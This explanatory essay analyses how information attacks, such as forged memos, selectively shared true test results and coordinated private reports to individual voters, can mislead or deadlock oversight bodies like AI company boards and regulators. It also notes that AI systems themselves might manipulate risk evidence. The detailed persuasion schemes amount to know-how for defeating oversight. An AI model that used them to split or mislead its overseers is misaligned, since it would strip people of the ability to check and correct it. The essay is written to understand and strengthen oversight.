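# Information attacks that divide human oversight bodies, and how well such bodies withstand them

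## What oversight bodies do and how they can be divided

An oversight body is a group of people with authority to approve, halt, investigate or formally advise on the conduct of others, such as a company board, a regulator or a safety team. Its members seldom witness what they judge. They rely on test results, reports and testimony from other people, often the people they oversee. Someone who controls part of that information can mislead the whole body, or can split it by leaving its members with different beliefs about the facts or about whom to trust.

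*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a deliberate activity in which people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. It notes that the work is often divided among individuals, levels of a hierarchy or separate organisations. Oversight can fail because an overseer misses a fault, or sees it but lacks the power to act. The paper warns of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Researchers now also treat oversight itself as needing protection, and *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) identifies the AI system, the overseers and the channel between them as possible targets of attack.

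### Boards, regulators and safety teams

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a seven-seat board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), common shareholders elect two directors, preferred shareholders elect one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four, though one of the Trust's seats was vacant in early October 2026. The Trust's trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its share offering, confirms that the directors the Trust elects will hold a majority of the seats.

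These directors get their formal account of a model's dangers from the company's own staff. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do about development and deployment. They then send the report, the comments and their decision to the board and the Trust. If the board does nothing, the decision stands. When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, they read the same report, so a false figure in it can reach both the directors and the people checking their evidence.

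The exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. In that case, a board that cannot agree delays the company. OpenAI's four-member safety panel, which Fortune (2025) reported can halt releases, also relies on what OpenAI describes as briefings from company leadership.

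At a regulator, staff investigate and commissioners vote. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces laws against deceptive and anticompetitive business practices, is examining Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies hold much of the information it needs. In October 2026 it subpoenaed both over safety incidents, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents, but the commission may still have trouble knowing which ones the company left out.

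The FTC has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. President Trump fired its two Democratic members in 2025, and in August 2026 the FTC listed only two commissioners. *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Chris Mufarrige, the nominee for an open seat, would be the third Republican. Mufarrige currently leads the agency's consumer protection work and, if confirmed, could vote on cases his own staff built. The law firm Steptoe explains that the commission can do business, such as voting to issue a complaint, with a majority of the commissioners who are in office and have not recused themselves from the matter. Without a vote, the commission cannot issue a complaint, and the company can continue as before.

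The experts who draft Anthropic's Risk Reports are a safety team that can advise and escalate but has no vote. They rely on model evaluations by colleagues and sometimes outside organisations. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide even if the experts disagree among themselves. Staff who think the company is breaking its policy can report this, anonymously if they wish, to that officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. In every case other people make the decision, so the team's influence depends on whether those people believe it.

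### The default and the blocking group

Suppose an AI developer has a seven-member board, and its safety team reports signs of danger in a model that customers already use. One director moves to halt the model, and the motion needs four votes. If it gets fewer, or never comes to a vote, the model stays in use. That is the default, meaning what happens if the body reaches no decision.

The blocking group is the smallest group of members that can stop a motion. With n members and q votes required, it has n − q + 1 members. Here that is 7 − 4 + 1 = 4, and requiring more votes would make the group smaller. Because the motion needs four votes in favour, a director's abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

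Anthropic's real board has six of its seven seats filled, so it could split three to three. loops reports that the chief executive then breaks the tie, if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. On an ordinary majority vote, three directors including the chief executive could therefore defeat a motion to halt a model, while it would take four without him. The tie-break prevents one kind of deadlock by letting one person decide, and under the company's policy that person has usually already approved the Risk Report in question.

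### Wrong decisions, deadlock and distrust

An information attack is a deliberate attempt to change what an oversight body decides, or whether it can decide, through the evidence it receives. The attacker may be a rival, an insider or the organisation under scrutiny. Anthropic also treats AI systems as possible attackers. Its policy recommends that, once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated key evidence.

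Evidence is fabricated if its content, stated author or stated origin is false. Examples include a test log with altered figures and an accurate memo under a false name. Selective framing means presenting true evidence in a chosen sample, order or context so that it misleads. For example, if a model failed 6 of 200 safety tests, one director might receive only the 6 failures and another only a batch of passes. Both sets of documents would be genuine, but each would mislead. Checking whether documents are authentic can expose a forgery but not selective framing.

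Whoever grants assessors access to evidence has the first say over what they can examine. In November 2026 four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, began assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, under a pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive. Limits on access make it harder for assessors to notice an information attack, but they are not attacks in themselves, because an attack must be a deliberate attempt to affect a decision.

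An oversight body is divided when its members disagree about the facts or about whom to trust in a way that impairs a decision. Disagreement alone does not count, since a board can argue at length and still decide well.

A forged document can lead a board to a wrong decision or prevent it from acting. Suppose the model on the seven-member board's agenda is dangerous, and the directors receive a memo, apparently from the head of the safety team, admitting that the team exaggerated the risk. If four directors believe the memo and vote against the halt, the board has made the wrong decision. The memo can also keep the model running without convincing anyone. If five directors favoured the halt beforehand and two of them now want to wait until somebody has checked the memo, only three votes for the halt remain.

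The damage can also outlast the correction. Suppose an inquiry exposes the forgery a month later. The directors may still wonder which colleague passed it round and why, and some may read the safety team's next report with a suspicion they cannot quite justify. An attacker who wanted lasting distrust could get it from a forgery that failed. (Nothing in this example establishes how often real directors react in this way; it shows only that one document could produce any of the three results.)

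Deadlock favours whoever benefits from the default. An attacker who wants the board to approve something new must persuade four directors to agree, whereas one who wants to keep an existing model running needs only four who do not vote to halt it. Those four can have incompatible reasons. One may think the model is safe, another may want more tests, a third may have stopped trusting the safety team, and a fourth may object to the procedure. Raising doubts usually takes less effort than persuading four people of a falsehood. Delay also helps the attacker, because the model keeps earning money while the board checks. If a model cannot launch without the board's approval, however, deadlock benefits a competitor instead.

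Two US regulators have been unable to act on some matters because of vacancies and conflicts of interest, not information attacks. Garrett's *Federal Election Commission* (2023) records that this campaign finance regulator had only three commissioners, too few for the quorum it needed to make policy, until the Senate confirmed three more on 9 December 2020. Kelley Drye's *What's Next at FTC Following Firings of Democratic Commissioners?* describes a narrower failure, in a single case about insulin. Two commissioners had recused themselves because of their earlier work for state governments, and after the firings of 2025 no sitting commissioner could rule on the motions in the case.

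How easily vacancies disable a regulator depends on its quorum rule. The FTC counts only the commissioners in office, so it can keep acting as members leave. Most agencies with a quorum set by statute need a majority of all seats, including vacant ones, according to a survey of 76 federal bodies in Bloomberg Law's *Litigators Urged to Challenge Potentially Inquorate Agencies*. The article's argument for such rules is that they make several people deliberate before an agency acts. They protect against a bad decision by one or two remaining members, but the agency stops working sooner as seats empty.

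### How one document can move two people apart

Two directors can read the same report and end up disagreeing more, without either reasoning badly. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give the claim afterwards.

Say a director puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%. Then an incident report arrives. The director thinks that such a report would turn up 60% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe. Out of 100 boards in this position, 20 would have a dangerous model and 12 of those would receive a report. The other 80 would have a safe model, and 8 of those would receive one. So 12 of the 20 reports come from boards with a dangerous model, and the director's posterior is 60%:

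(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

A colleague also starts at 20% but distrusts the report's author, believing they would have written it whether or not the model was dangerous. Evidence that is equally likely either way should not change the estimate, so the colleague stays at 20%. If both of them vote to halt whenever the probability of danger is above 50%, they vote on opposite sides. An attacker can therefore cause a split by targeting the author's reputation, without altering the report.

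### What counts as resilience

An oversight body is resilient if it can decide correctly and in time under attack, and recover after an attack has misled it. One could measure this by running the body through exercises, some with planted evidence and some without.

The most obvious measure is the rate of wrong decisions. A sensible decision can turn out badly through bad luck, so it is fairer to compare each decision with what the members would have decided on the genuine and complete evidence. Delay is the extra time the board takes under attack, and it matters most where the default does harm every day. Detection needs two figures, how many planted items the members catch and how many genuine ones they wrongly reject, because a board that called every document a forgery would catch all the forgeries but ignore every true warning. Recovery covers how long the board takes to reverse a bad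 decision once it learns of the attack, and whether the members go back to relying on one another and on the sources that proved honest.

Improving one of these figures can worsen another. If an outside laboratory had to repeat every safety test before a vote, the board would probably make fewer mistakes but would certainly take longer. If a dangerous model were already in use, the extra weeks might do more harm than the forgery the repeated tests were meant to catch.

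Agreement is not on the list, because members can agree and still be wrong. One seven-member board might vote unanimously to keep a dangerous model running because every director believed the same falsified test result, while another might vote four to three to halt it after a bitter argument. The unanimous board would look healthier to an outsider, but it would have failed. Its mistake might also last longer, because no dissenter would ask for the original test logs. After the firings at the FTC, Steptoe expected a commission of two members from the same party to work much as one with three would. That may well be right about how readily the two will agree, but it doesn't show that they would spot a doctored document.

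## How selected true evidence splits a group

True documents can divide a board as thoroughly as doctored ones if someone chooses which director reads which documents. Suppose a safety team ran the same test on an AI model 20 times, and the model failed five times. All the directors accept that an unsafe model fails 30% of these runs and a safe one fails 10%. Each director starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the model is unsafe.

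How far the results should move that figure depends on their likelihood ratio. This is the probability of getting those results from an unsafe model, divided by the probability of getting them from a safe one. Each failure contributes a factor of 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each pass a factor of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. For five failures and 15 passes:

(0.3/0.1)^5 × (0.7/0.9)^15 ≈ 5.6

A director who starts at even odds therefore ends at odds of 5.6 to 1, a probability of 5.6/6.6, or about 85%. Suppose an executive sends some directors only the ten runs that contain all five failures and sends the other directors only the remaining ten.

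| Runs a director sees | Failures | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 5 | 5.6 | 85% |
| The ten with every failure | 5 | 69 | 99% |
| The other ten | 0 | 0.08 | 7% |

Every result was true and every director did the sum correctly, yet they would vote on opposite sides of a motion to halt the model. (An executive who knew the voting rule could also choose which directors got which batch.)

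If the directors share their runs, the two likelihood ratios multiply back to 5.6 and everyone arrives at 85%. Sharing only their conclusions is much less useful. The average of 99% and 7% is 53%, which is roughly where they all started, although the full record is fairly strong evidence of danger.

The directors mistakenly treated ten chosen runs as if they were random. A director who knew that the executive had picked the ten worst runs out of 20 could work out the whole record. Five of those ten were passes, so the other ten runs must all have been passes too, and the director would arrive at 85% again. A director who knew that the ten clean runs were the ten best would learn almost nothing from them and stay at about 50%, since even an unsafe model usually passes at least ten runs in 20.

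### The tobacco strategy as a model

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a sender who misleads people with real results. The idea comes from the US tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to cigarettes and questioned the rest. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call this kind of campaign the tobacco strategy.

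In the model, scientists compare two options, such as two medical treatments. Everyone knows that option A works half the time. Option B works a little more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either 55% or 45%. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, the scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while the others use A and learn nothing new about B. All the scientists then use Bayes' rule, the method in the calculation above, to update their confidence based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. The simulation stops when every scientist has given up on B or every scientist is more than 99% sure that B is better.

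Policymakers run no trials and instead update on the results of some of the scientists. Each starts out sceptical, giving B less than a 50% chance of being better than A. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and forwards to all the policymakers only those in which B happened to do worse than A. The policymakers update on these as they would on any other result.

The authors ran each setting 1,000 times and excluded the runs in which the scientists reached the wrong answer. In many settings, the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

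Suppose that B works 55% of the time and that 20 scientists each try it ten times in a round. Each success multiplies the odds on B by 0.55/0.45 and each failure divides them by the same amount, so only the surplus of successes over failures matters. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a surplus of one. But about 26% of the studies, or five of the 20, will have more failures than successes by chance. These studies have an average of three more failures than successes, so by passing them on, the propagandist can report about 16 more failures than successes each round.

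A policymaker who follows 10 of the scientists gets a surplus of 10 from them and a deficit of 16 from the propagandist, and drifts towards the wrong answer. One who follows 18 gets a surplus of 18 and the same deficit of 16, and drifts towards the right one. The same propaganda has put the two on opposite sides, though neither has received a false result.

This also held in the simulations, where policymakers were harder to deceive if they consulted more scientists or if those scientists ran larger studies. If each study in the example had 100 trials instead of ten, about 13% would still come out the wrong way. But the average study would have a surplus of ten, while the propagandist's total would stay at about 16, so following two scientists would be enough. A bigger real difference between the options also helps policymakers, because fewer studies come out the wrong way.

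More research doesn't necessarily help. If a policymaker can follow only ten scientists and the field grows from 20 to 40, the propagandist has twice as many misleading results to choose from, while the policymaker hears no more from honest sources. Slow agreement among the scientists can also hurt, because when the propagandist is winning each round of debate, every additional round takes the policymakers further from the truth.

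### Selecting, producing and faking results

Weatherall and colleagues also simulated "biased production", in which the propagandist tests B by the same honest methods as everyone else but publishes only the unfavourable results. The best tactic is to make each study as small as possible. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B and leave nothing to publish, but 1,000 studies of one trial each would yield about 450 failures to publish and 550 successes to withhold. Adding independent scientists always helps the policymakers in this case, because the propagandist doesn't use their work.

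The authors think that selective sharing is often the more effective of the two, particularly when many scientists study a hard question with small studies. It costs little, since other people have paid for the research. Independent work is also harder to dismiss than a company's own studies, which readers may reject because of who paid for them. The tobacco industry even supported sound research by Wilhelm Hueper showing that asbestos causes lung cancer, because it drew attention away from cigarettes.

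They make a similar case against fraud, which they consider riskier than selection and often less effective. A propagandist who can find enough real results has no need to invent any, and nobody can expose those results as fakes. The model doesn't test this argument, since no one in it fabricates anything, and they don't estimate how often forgers get caught. The argument also depends on having plenty of real results that vary by chance. If a board will decide on one signed memo, a propagandist has nothing to select from, and a forgery might be much more effective.

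People can bias a sample without meaning to. In another version of the model, the policymakers heard only from a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. They still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist reported everything, and in many settings more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random. Balanced reporting never did better than either alternative. A board secretary who puts one paper from each side into the meeting pack, whatever the weight of evidence behind them, may well have the same effect.

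The model strengthens the propagandist by counting a study twice when a policymaker follows the scientist who produced it and the propagandist also forwards it. The authors defend this as a way to represent how repetition gives evidence extra weight. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the pattern remained. In the example with 20 scientists, removing it lowers the minimum number a policymaker has to follow to drift toward the correct belief from 16 to nine.

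The policymakers are also more gullible than a director ought to be, because they never ask who chose the results. The authors acknowledge that a model can't establish that the tobacco campaign delayed regulation, and they rely on the historical record for that claim. The policymakers also never talk to one another. Directors do, and one might expect a good discussion to combine the evidence each of them has seen.

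### What groups leave out of a discussion

Psychologists test this with an exercise called a hidden profile, in which the full evidence favours one option but each member's share of it favours another. In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad.

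In some groups, every student read the complete profiles. In others, each student's sheet listed all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each student. In one version, each sheet also listed all four of B's good points and only one of the bad ones. The four students still had the complete profiles between them, and the researchers had warned everyone that their colleagues might know things they did not.

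Of the 18 groups that had read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with divided information, 18% did, compared with the third expected by chance. In the version that favoured B, discussion made the result slightly worse, with support for B rising from 61% of students beforehand to 75% afterwards.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by how many members of the group know each fact. Suppose each student has a 30% chance of remembering a given fact and bringing it up. A fact that only one student knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7^4). People also tend to bring up whatever supports the candidate they already like. The students' memories fit this account. After the discussion, those with divided information recalled more of the winner's good points than before, but no more of the bad points, which other members of their group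 could have told them.

In a further version, the researchers arranged the sheets so that early support would split between B and C, expecting disagreement to make the students examine the evidence more thoroughly. These groups did no better. Two of the 17 chose A, compared with five of the 21 in which most students had leaned towards B. All seven successful groups happened to include at least two students who preferred A from the start. This suggests that a board can argue over two bad options without anyone mentioning the facts that favour a better one.

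Later work has mostly confirmed the result. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. In that analysis, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the information. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations from the same analysis, which suggest that mentioning unique information matters more than dwelling on it. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of the members' unique information came out, and of 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on that information.

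*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better. But teams shared less when their members held different information or came from different backgrounds, even though those teams had the most to share.

*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which participants all had the same goals and were paid according to how well they chose. Most groups still picked the worse option, which partly answers the objection that students choosing an imaginary president may not try very hard.

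Board members did no better than students. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a hidden profile to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, about three-quarters of whom sat on supervisory boards, which monitor an organisation's managers. They worked in groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a management job. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, eight chose the best candidate. The groups were generally confident in their choice, but the confident ones were no more likely to be right. In 35 groups, at least two of the three members had preferred the same candidate beforehand, and 29 of those groups chose that candidate.

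This experiment is the closest of these to a real oversight body, though its groups were random threesomes at a professional meeting rather than boards that had worked together. Participants handed in their information sheets before the discussion and had to argue from memory, whereas directors can usually bring their papers. The researchers also had no comparison groups with all the information, only a pre-test in which eight board members read the full profiles and all chose the right candidate. Nobody in any of these experiments tried to mislead the group, but the researchers handed out true information much as an attacker would, and that was enough to produce confident wrong decisions.

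### Why talking only partly repairs the damage

Discussion helps somewhat. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of people three hidden-profile tasks. Accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, still well short of the 60.4% people reached when they had all the facts from the start.

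Some of the remaining gap comes from how people treat a new fact once they hear it. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and others that nearly half of all groups would fail a hidden profile even if members shared every fact, because people cling to the option they first preferred. They also describe an experiment in which 61% of participants who didn't know what their colleagues favoured found the best option, compared with 28% of those who did know. Among the directors with the split test record, those at 7% might hear about the five failures and explain them away, especially if they already knew that most of the board wanted to keep the model.

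Repetition can also distort the discussion. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes that members are more likely to raise and repeat the arguments they all know. If three directors have read the same favourable test and each mentions it, a fourth may think there were three tests. The same double counting occurs in the tobacco model, where a propagandist causes it instead of colleagues.

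Groups of AI agents have shown a similar weakness. Li and colleagues tested 15 language models from 2025 or earlier on 65 tasks. Groups whose agents each held only part of the information were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all of it were right 80.7% of the time. With GPT-4.1, discussion raised the accuracy of three-agent groups by 35 percentage points, but that of seven-agent groups by less than one. When the researchers made every agent disclose all its information in its opening message, accuracy on a set of 18 tasks rose from 4% to 93%. The agents had failed to share the facts but could use them once they were shared, whereas people often fail at both. Rules for discussion can help, though results in human groups have so far been mixed.

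### When everyone reads the same evidence

Even if the whole board reads all 20 test runs, directors who started with different priors can finish further apart than they began. A likelihood ratio of 5.6 moves one director from 50% to 85%, but a colleague only from 1% to 5%. Both move in the same direction, yet the gap between them grows from 49 percentage points to about 80. However, as long as they agree on how often safe and unsafe models fail, no set of results can raise one director's estimate and lower the other's.

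A difference in trust can split a group. Say the company sends the board a report concluding that the model is safe. Two directors both start at a 50% probability of danger, but they disagree about when the company would write such a report, and at most one of them is right. The first believes the company would write it 90% of the time if the model were safe and 30% of the time if it were not, so her probability of danger falls to 25%. The second has come to think that the company produces reassuring reports mainly when it has something to hide. He puts the figures at 40% and 80%, so his probability of danger rises to 67%.

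Different priors can also lead people who trusted a source equally to trust it differently. Suppose the board hires an outside tester it knows nothing about. Two directors think the tester is equally likely to be careful, and right 90% of the time, or careless, and right half the time. One puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 90% and the other at 10%. The tester then reports that the model is unsafe.

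The director who expected danger thinks a careful tester had an 82% chance of reporting it and a careless one 50%, so the report raises this director's trust in the tester from 50% to 62%. The director who expected safety gives a careful tester only an 18% chance of reporting danger, so trust falls to 26%. Their estimates of the probability of danger have moved slightly closer together, to 95% and 21%. But they now disagree about the tester, whom they had judged identically before the report, and that will affect how they read the next one.

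These calculations are about ideal reasoners. Weatherall and colleagues mention earlier modelling by two of them in which some apparently sensible ways of discounting unreliable sources left a community permanently polarised.

Experiments give some support to the part about trust. In one that Nicholson and colleagues describe, participants exchanged information with a fictitious partner. They rated both the partner's competence and the information more highly when the information supported the choice they already preferred. The calculation about the tester predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that people like being agreed with.

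The idea that the same evidence drives people's factual beliefs in opposite directions has less support. In the best-known experiment, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it the same two accounts of research, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. Each side found the research it agreed with more convincing and reported holding its original view more strongly afterwards. But the students were describing how their own opinions had changed, which people may not judge very accurately. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, and found that people on both sides generally moved in the direction of the evidence they read. If directors behave like those respondents, board members who have all read the same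 complete file will mostly move the same way, and a split is more likely to come from distrust of whoever compiled it.

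## How telling members different things exploits a voting rule

Private persuasion means giving different members different reports to influence the vote. An attacker who can address directors one at a time only needs to mislead enough of them to block a motion.

In this example, the same seven-member board is voting on a motion to halt a model. Each director thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is safe, and will vote to halt it if it seems more likely to be dangerous than safe. Without more information, they would vote unanimously to halt it. An executive knows whether the model is safe and wants to keep it running either way. Before the vote, the executive sends each director a report that reads either "safe" or "danger".

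### One report for everyone

If every director gets the same report, an executive who always writes "safe" achieves nothing, because directors who know this will ignore the report. The report has to be right often enough to be worth following.

Suppose 100 boards are in this position, 30 with a safe model and 70 with a dangerous one. The executive writes "safe" in all 30 safe cases. Directors will accept a "safe" report as long as it also appears in at most 30 of the dangerous cases, since safety is then at least as likely as danger. One public report can therefore prevent a needed halt in 30 of the 70 dangerous cases, or 43%. In the other 40, the executive has to write "danger" and lose the vote.

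### A different report for each director

The limit of 30 false reports applies to each director separately, so the seven of them will accept 210 in total. A false public report uses up seven of these, one for each director. But if a halt needs four votes, the executive can block it in a dangerous case by sending "safe" to only four directors, picked at random each time, and "danger" to the other three. At four per case, 210 false reports cover 52.5 of the 70 cases, or 75%. If a halt needs five votes, three directors can block it, so 210 false reports are enough for the executive to prevent a halt in all 70 cases.

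The same reasoning works for a board of any size. Let p be the probability that the model is safe, n the number of members and b the size of the blocking group. If the model is safe, everyone gets a "safe" report. If it is dangerous, then with probability r the executive sends "safe" to b members chosen at random, and otherwise sends "danger" to everyone. A particular member is in the chosen group b/n of the time. When she reads "safe", she goes along if a safe model is at least as likely to have produced that report as a dangerous one:

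p ≥ (1 − p) × r × (b/n)

Rearranging gives the highest rate at which the executive can block a needed halt:

r ≤ (p/(1 − p)) × (n/b), up to a maximum of 1

For this board, the limit is 3/b. That is 3/7 when the executive has to convince everyone, 3/4 with a blocking group of four, and 1 with a blocking group of three.

A rule that demands five votes for a halt may look like ordinary caution, but here it guarantees that the executive wins. (Demanding five votes to keep the model running would have the opposite effect and hold the executive to 60%.)

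In *Persuading Strategic Voters*, Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020) prove that no other set of reports serves the sender better against members who vote like this. In their example, a government needs two votes out of three for a ban on cars that has a 30% chance of doing good. Sharing honest research with the committee would win the vote 30% of the time, and sharing a slanted study 60%. The government can raise this to 75% with private reports, by hiring an honest economist, who reports to one member chosen at random, and a partisan one, who reports to the other two. No member knows which economist wrote the report she receives.

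The executive has to coordinate the reports. If the executive randomized each director's report independently, with each still reading "safe" in three-sevenths of dangerous cases, four or more directors would get "safe" in only 35% of those cases, which is worse for the executive than a public report. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, found in a related model that a sender does no better with private reports than with a public one. Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, attributed that result to the private reports in her model being independent of one another.

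### What the calculation assumes

The directors are assumed to know the executive's scheme, including how often it produces a false "safe". This is a generous assumption about them. Directors who trusted the executive without question would accept "safe" every time, so the executive would not need a scheme.

The executive also has to stick to the scheme. With a four-vote rule, that means sending everyone "danger" in a quarter of the dangerous cases, even though lying would save the model each time. *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) mentions reputation as one reason a sender might keep to such a commitment. That reason seems doubtful for an executive facing a single vote, but more believable for a testing laboratory whose clients have learned its error rates over the years.

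Finally, each director votes on her own report alone and doesn't compare it with anyone else's. The scheme is much more fragile here.

### What happens when directors compare reports

Equivocation means that one source tells different recipients incompatible things, and it works only while the recipients don't find out. Under this scheme nobody gets a "danger" report about a safe model, so a single "danger" report proves that the model is dangerous. Whenever the executive blocks a halt under the four-vote rule, three directors have a "danger" report. If one of them reads hers out before the vote, and the others believe her, the board halts the model.

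If the directors always share their reports, the executive does no better with separate reports than with a single public one, and can prevent only 43% of needed halts. Chan and colleagues say the same of their own model, in which private persuasion reduces to public persuasion when members can talk freely.

Sharing reports among only a few directors may achieve nothing. Suppose three directors sit on an audit committee and show one another everything, but tell the other four nothing. The executive can then treat the committee as a single reader. In 30 of the 70 dangerous cases, the executive sends "safe" to the whole committee and one outsider, and in another 22.5 to all four outsiders. No director gets more than 30 false reports, yet the executive blocks 75% of needed halts. If the committee has four members, the three directors outside it cannot block a halt by themselves. The executive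 must then deceive the committee every time, and can block only 43% of needed halts.

In *Persuading Communicating Voters*, Kerman and Tenev (2022) study this more generally, with members who see only their direct contacts' messages. They find that the sender often keeps the full advantage despite this limited sharing.

Private conversations can do harm even when everyone is honest. In *Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*, Buechel and Mechtenberg (2016) studied juries in which some members had evidence and could recommend a vote to their own circle. If a few informed members had much larger audiences than the rest, following their advice could make the verdict worse, because one person's fallible evidence then moved many votes. A laboratory experiment supported this prediction. So a director with a worrying report does better to raise it in the meeting than to call two allies the night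 before.

### When would my vote matter?

A director who keeps her report to herself can still see through the simplest version of this scheme. Say a halt needs four votes and her report reads "safe". If the model is safe, all seven reports read "safe", nobody votes to halt, and her vote changes nothing. If the model is dangerous, three colleagues have "danger" reports and will vote to halt, so hers would be the fourth vote. Her vote makes a difference only when the model is dangerous, so she should vote to halt despite her report. Economists call this the swing voter's curse.

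The executive can get around this by sending "safe" to one more director than necessary. With five "safe" reports, only two directors vote to halt, so no single director can bring the total to four by switching. Each success now requires an extra false report, so the executive's success rate falls from 75% to 60%, or from 100% to 75% if a halt needs five votes. Kerman and colleagues prove that this is the highest success rate a sender can achieve with members who weigh their own report and also consider when their vote would matter.

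| Votes needed to halt | Blocking group | One public report | Private reports to a blocking group | Private reports to one extra member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 43% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 3 | 43% | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 2 | 43% | 100% | 100% |

*Share of needed halts that the executive can prevent on the seven-member board*

A director who considers only the cases where her vote would be decisive is easier to fool than one who ignores whether it would be. Chan and colleagues describe a strategy that almost always works against the first kind of director. On this board, the executive could send "safe" to all seven directors in 99 cases out of 100, whatever the truth, so that no single vote was decisive. In the remaining case, the reports would depend on the truth. If the model was safe, four directors would get "safe" and three "danger", and if it was dangerous,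 all seven would get "danger". A "safe" vote is then decisive only when the model is safe, so a director who considers only decisive votes will always follow her report. She overlooks that a report that is nearly always "safe" gives her almost no information, and that the model is still about 70% likely to be dangerous.

Chan and colleagues exclude such tricks by requiring that more recommendations in the sender's favour always go with stronger evidence. Private reports then help the sender only if some members are easier to convince than others. Suppose a sender wants a three-member committee to approve a new model, which takes two votes. Each member starts out thinking the model is 50% likely to be safe, and they need to be 60%, 75% and 80% sure before voting yes. A public report has to convince the 75% member, so it gives the 60% member more evidence than she needs. With private reports,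 the sender can use that surplus to win over the 80% member some of the time, so other pairs of members can also approve the model. By their formula, an unsafe model then gets approved 42% of the time instead of 33%. The advantage disappears if approval has to be unanimous, because only one group of members can then approve the model.

A later paper, *Pivotal Persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), assumes that voting for the sender's choice harms each member personally, to differing degrees. Private reports still help the sender, but the sender can never guarantee success if every member, deciding alone, would refuse without persuasion.

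### Members who want different things

The gap between private and public persuasion can be as wide as possible when members have different interests. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (Castiglioni and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with seven voters, adapted here to a board of directors. A proposal needs four votes and will benefit one of three regions, each equally likely. Six directors represent the regions, two for each region. Each gains half a point if the proposal passes and benefits her region, and loses a full point if it passes and benefits another. The seventh director always supports it.

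A director from one of the regions will vote yes only if her region is at least two-thirds likely to benefit. Two regions can't both be two-thirds likely to benefit, so a public report can persuade the pair of directors from at most one region. Together with the seventh director, that makes at most three votes, so the proposal always fails.

If the sender reports to each director privately, the proposal always passes. The sender recommends a yes vote to the two directors whose region will benefit, to the seventh director, and to one of the other four at random. A director therefore gets this recommendation every time her own region benefits and a quarter of the time when one of the other two regions does. When she gets it, the probability that her region will benefit is exactly two-thirds, so she votes yes.

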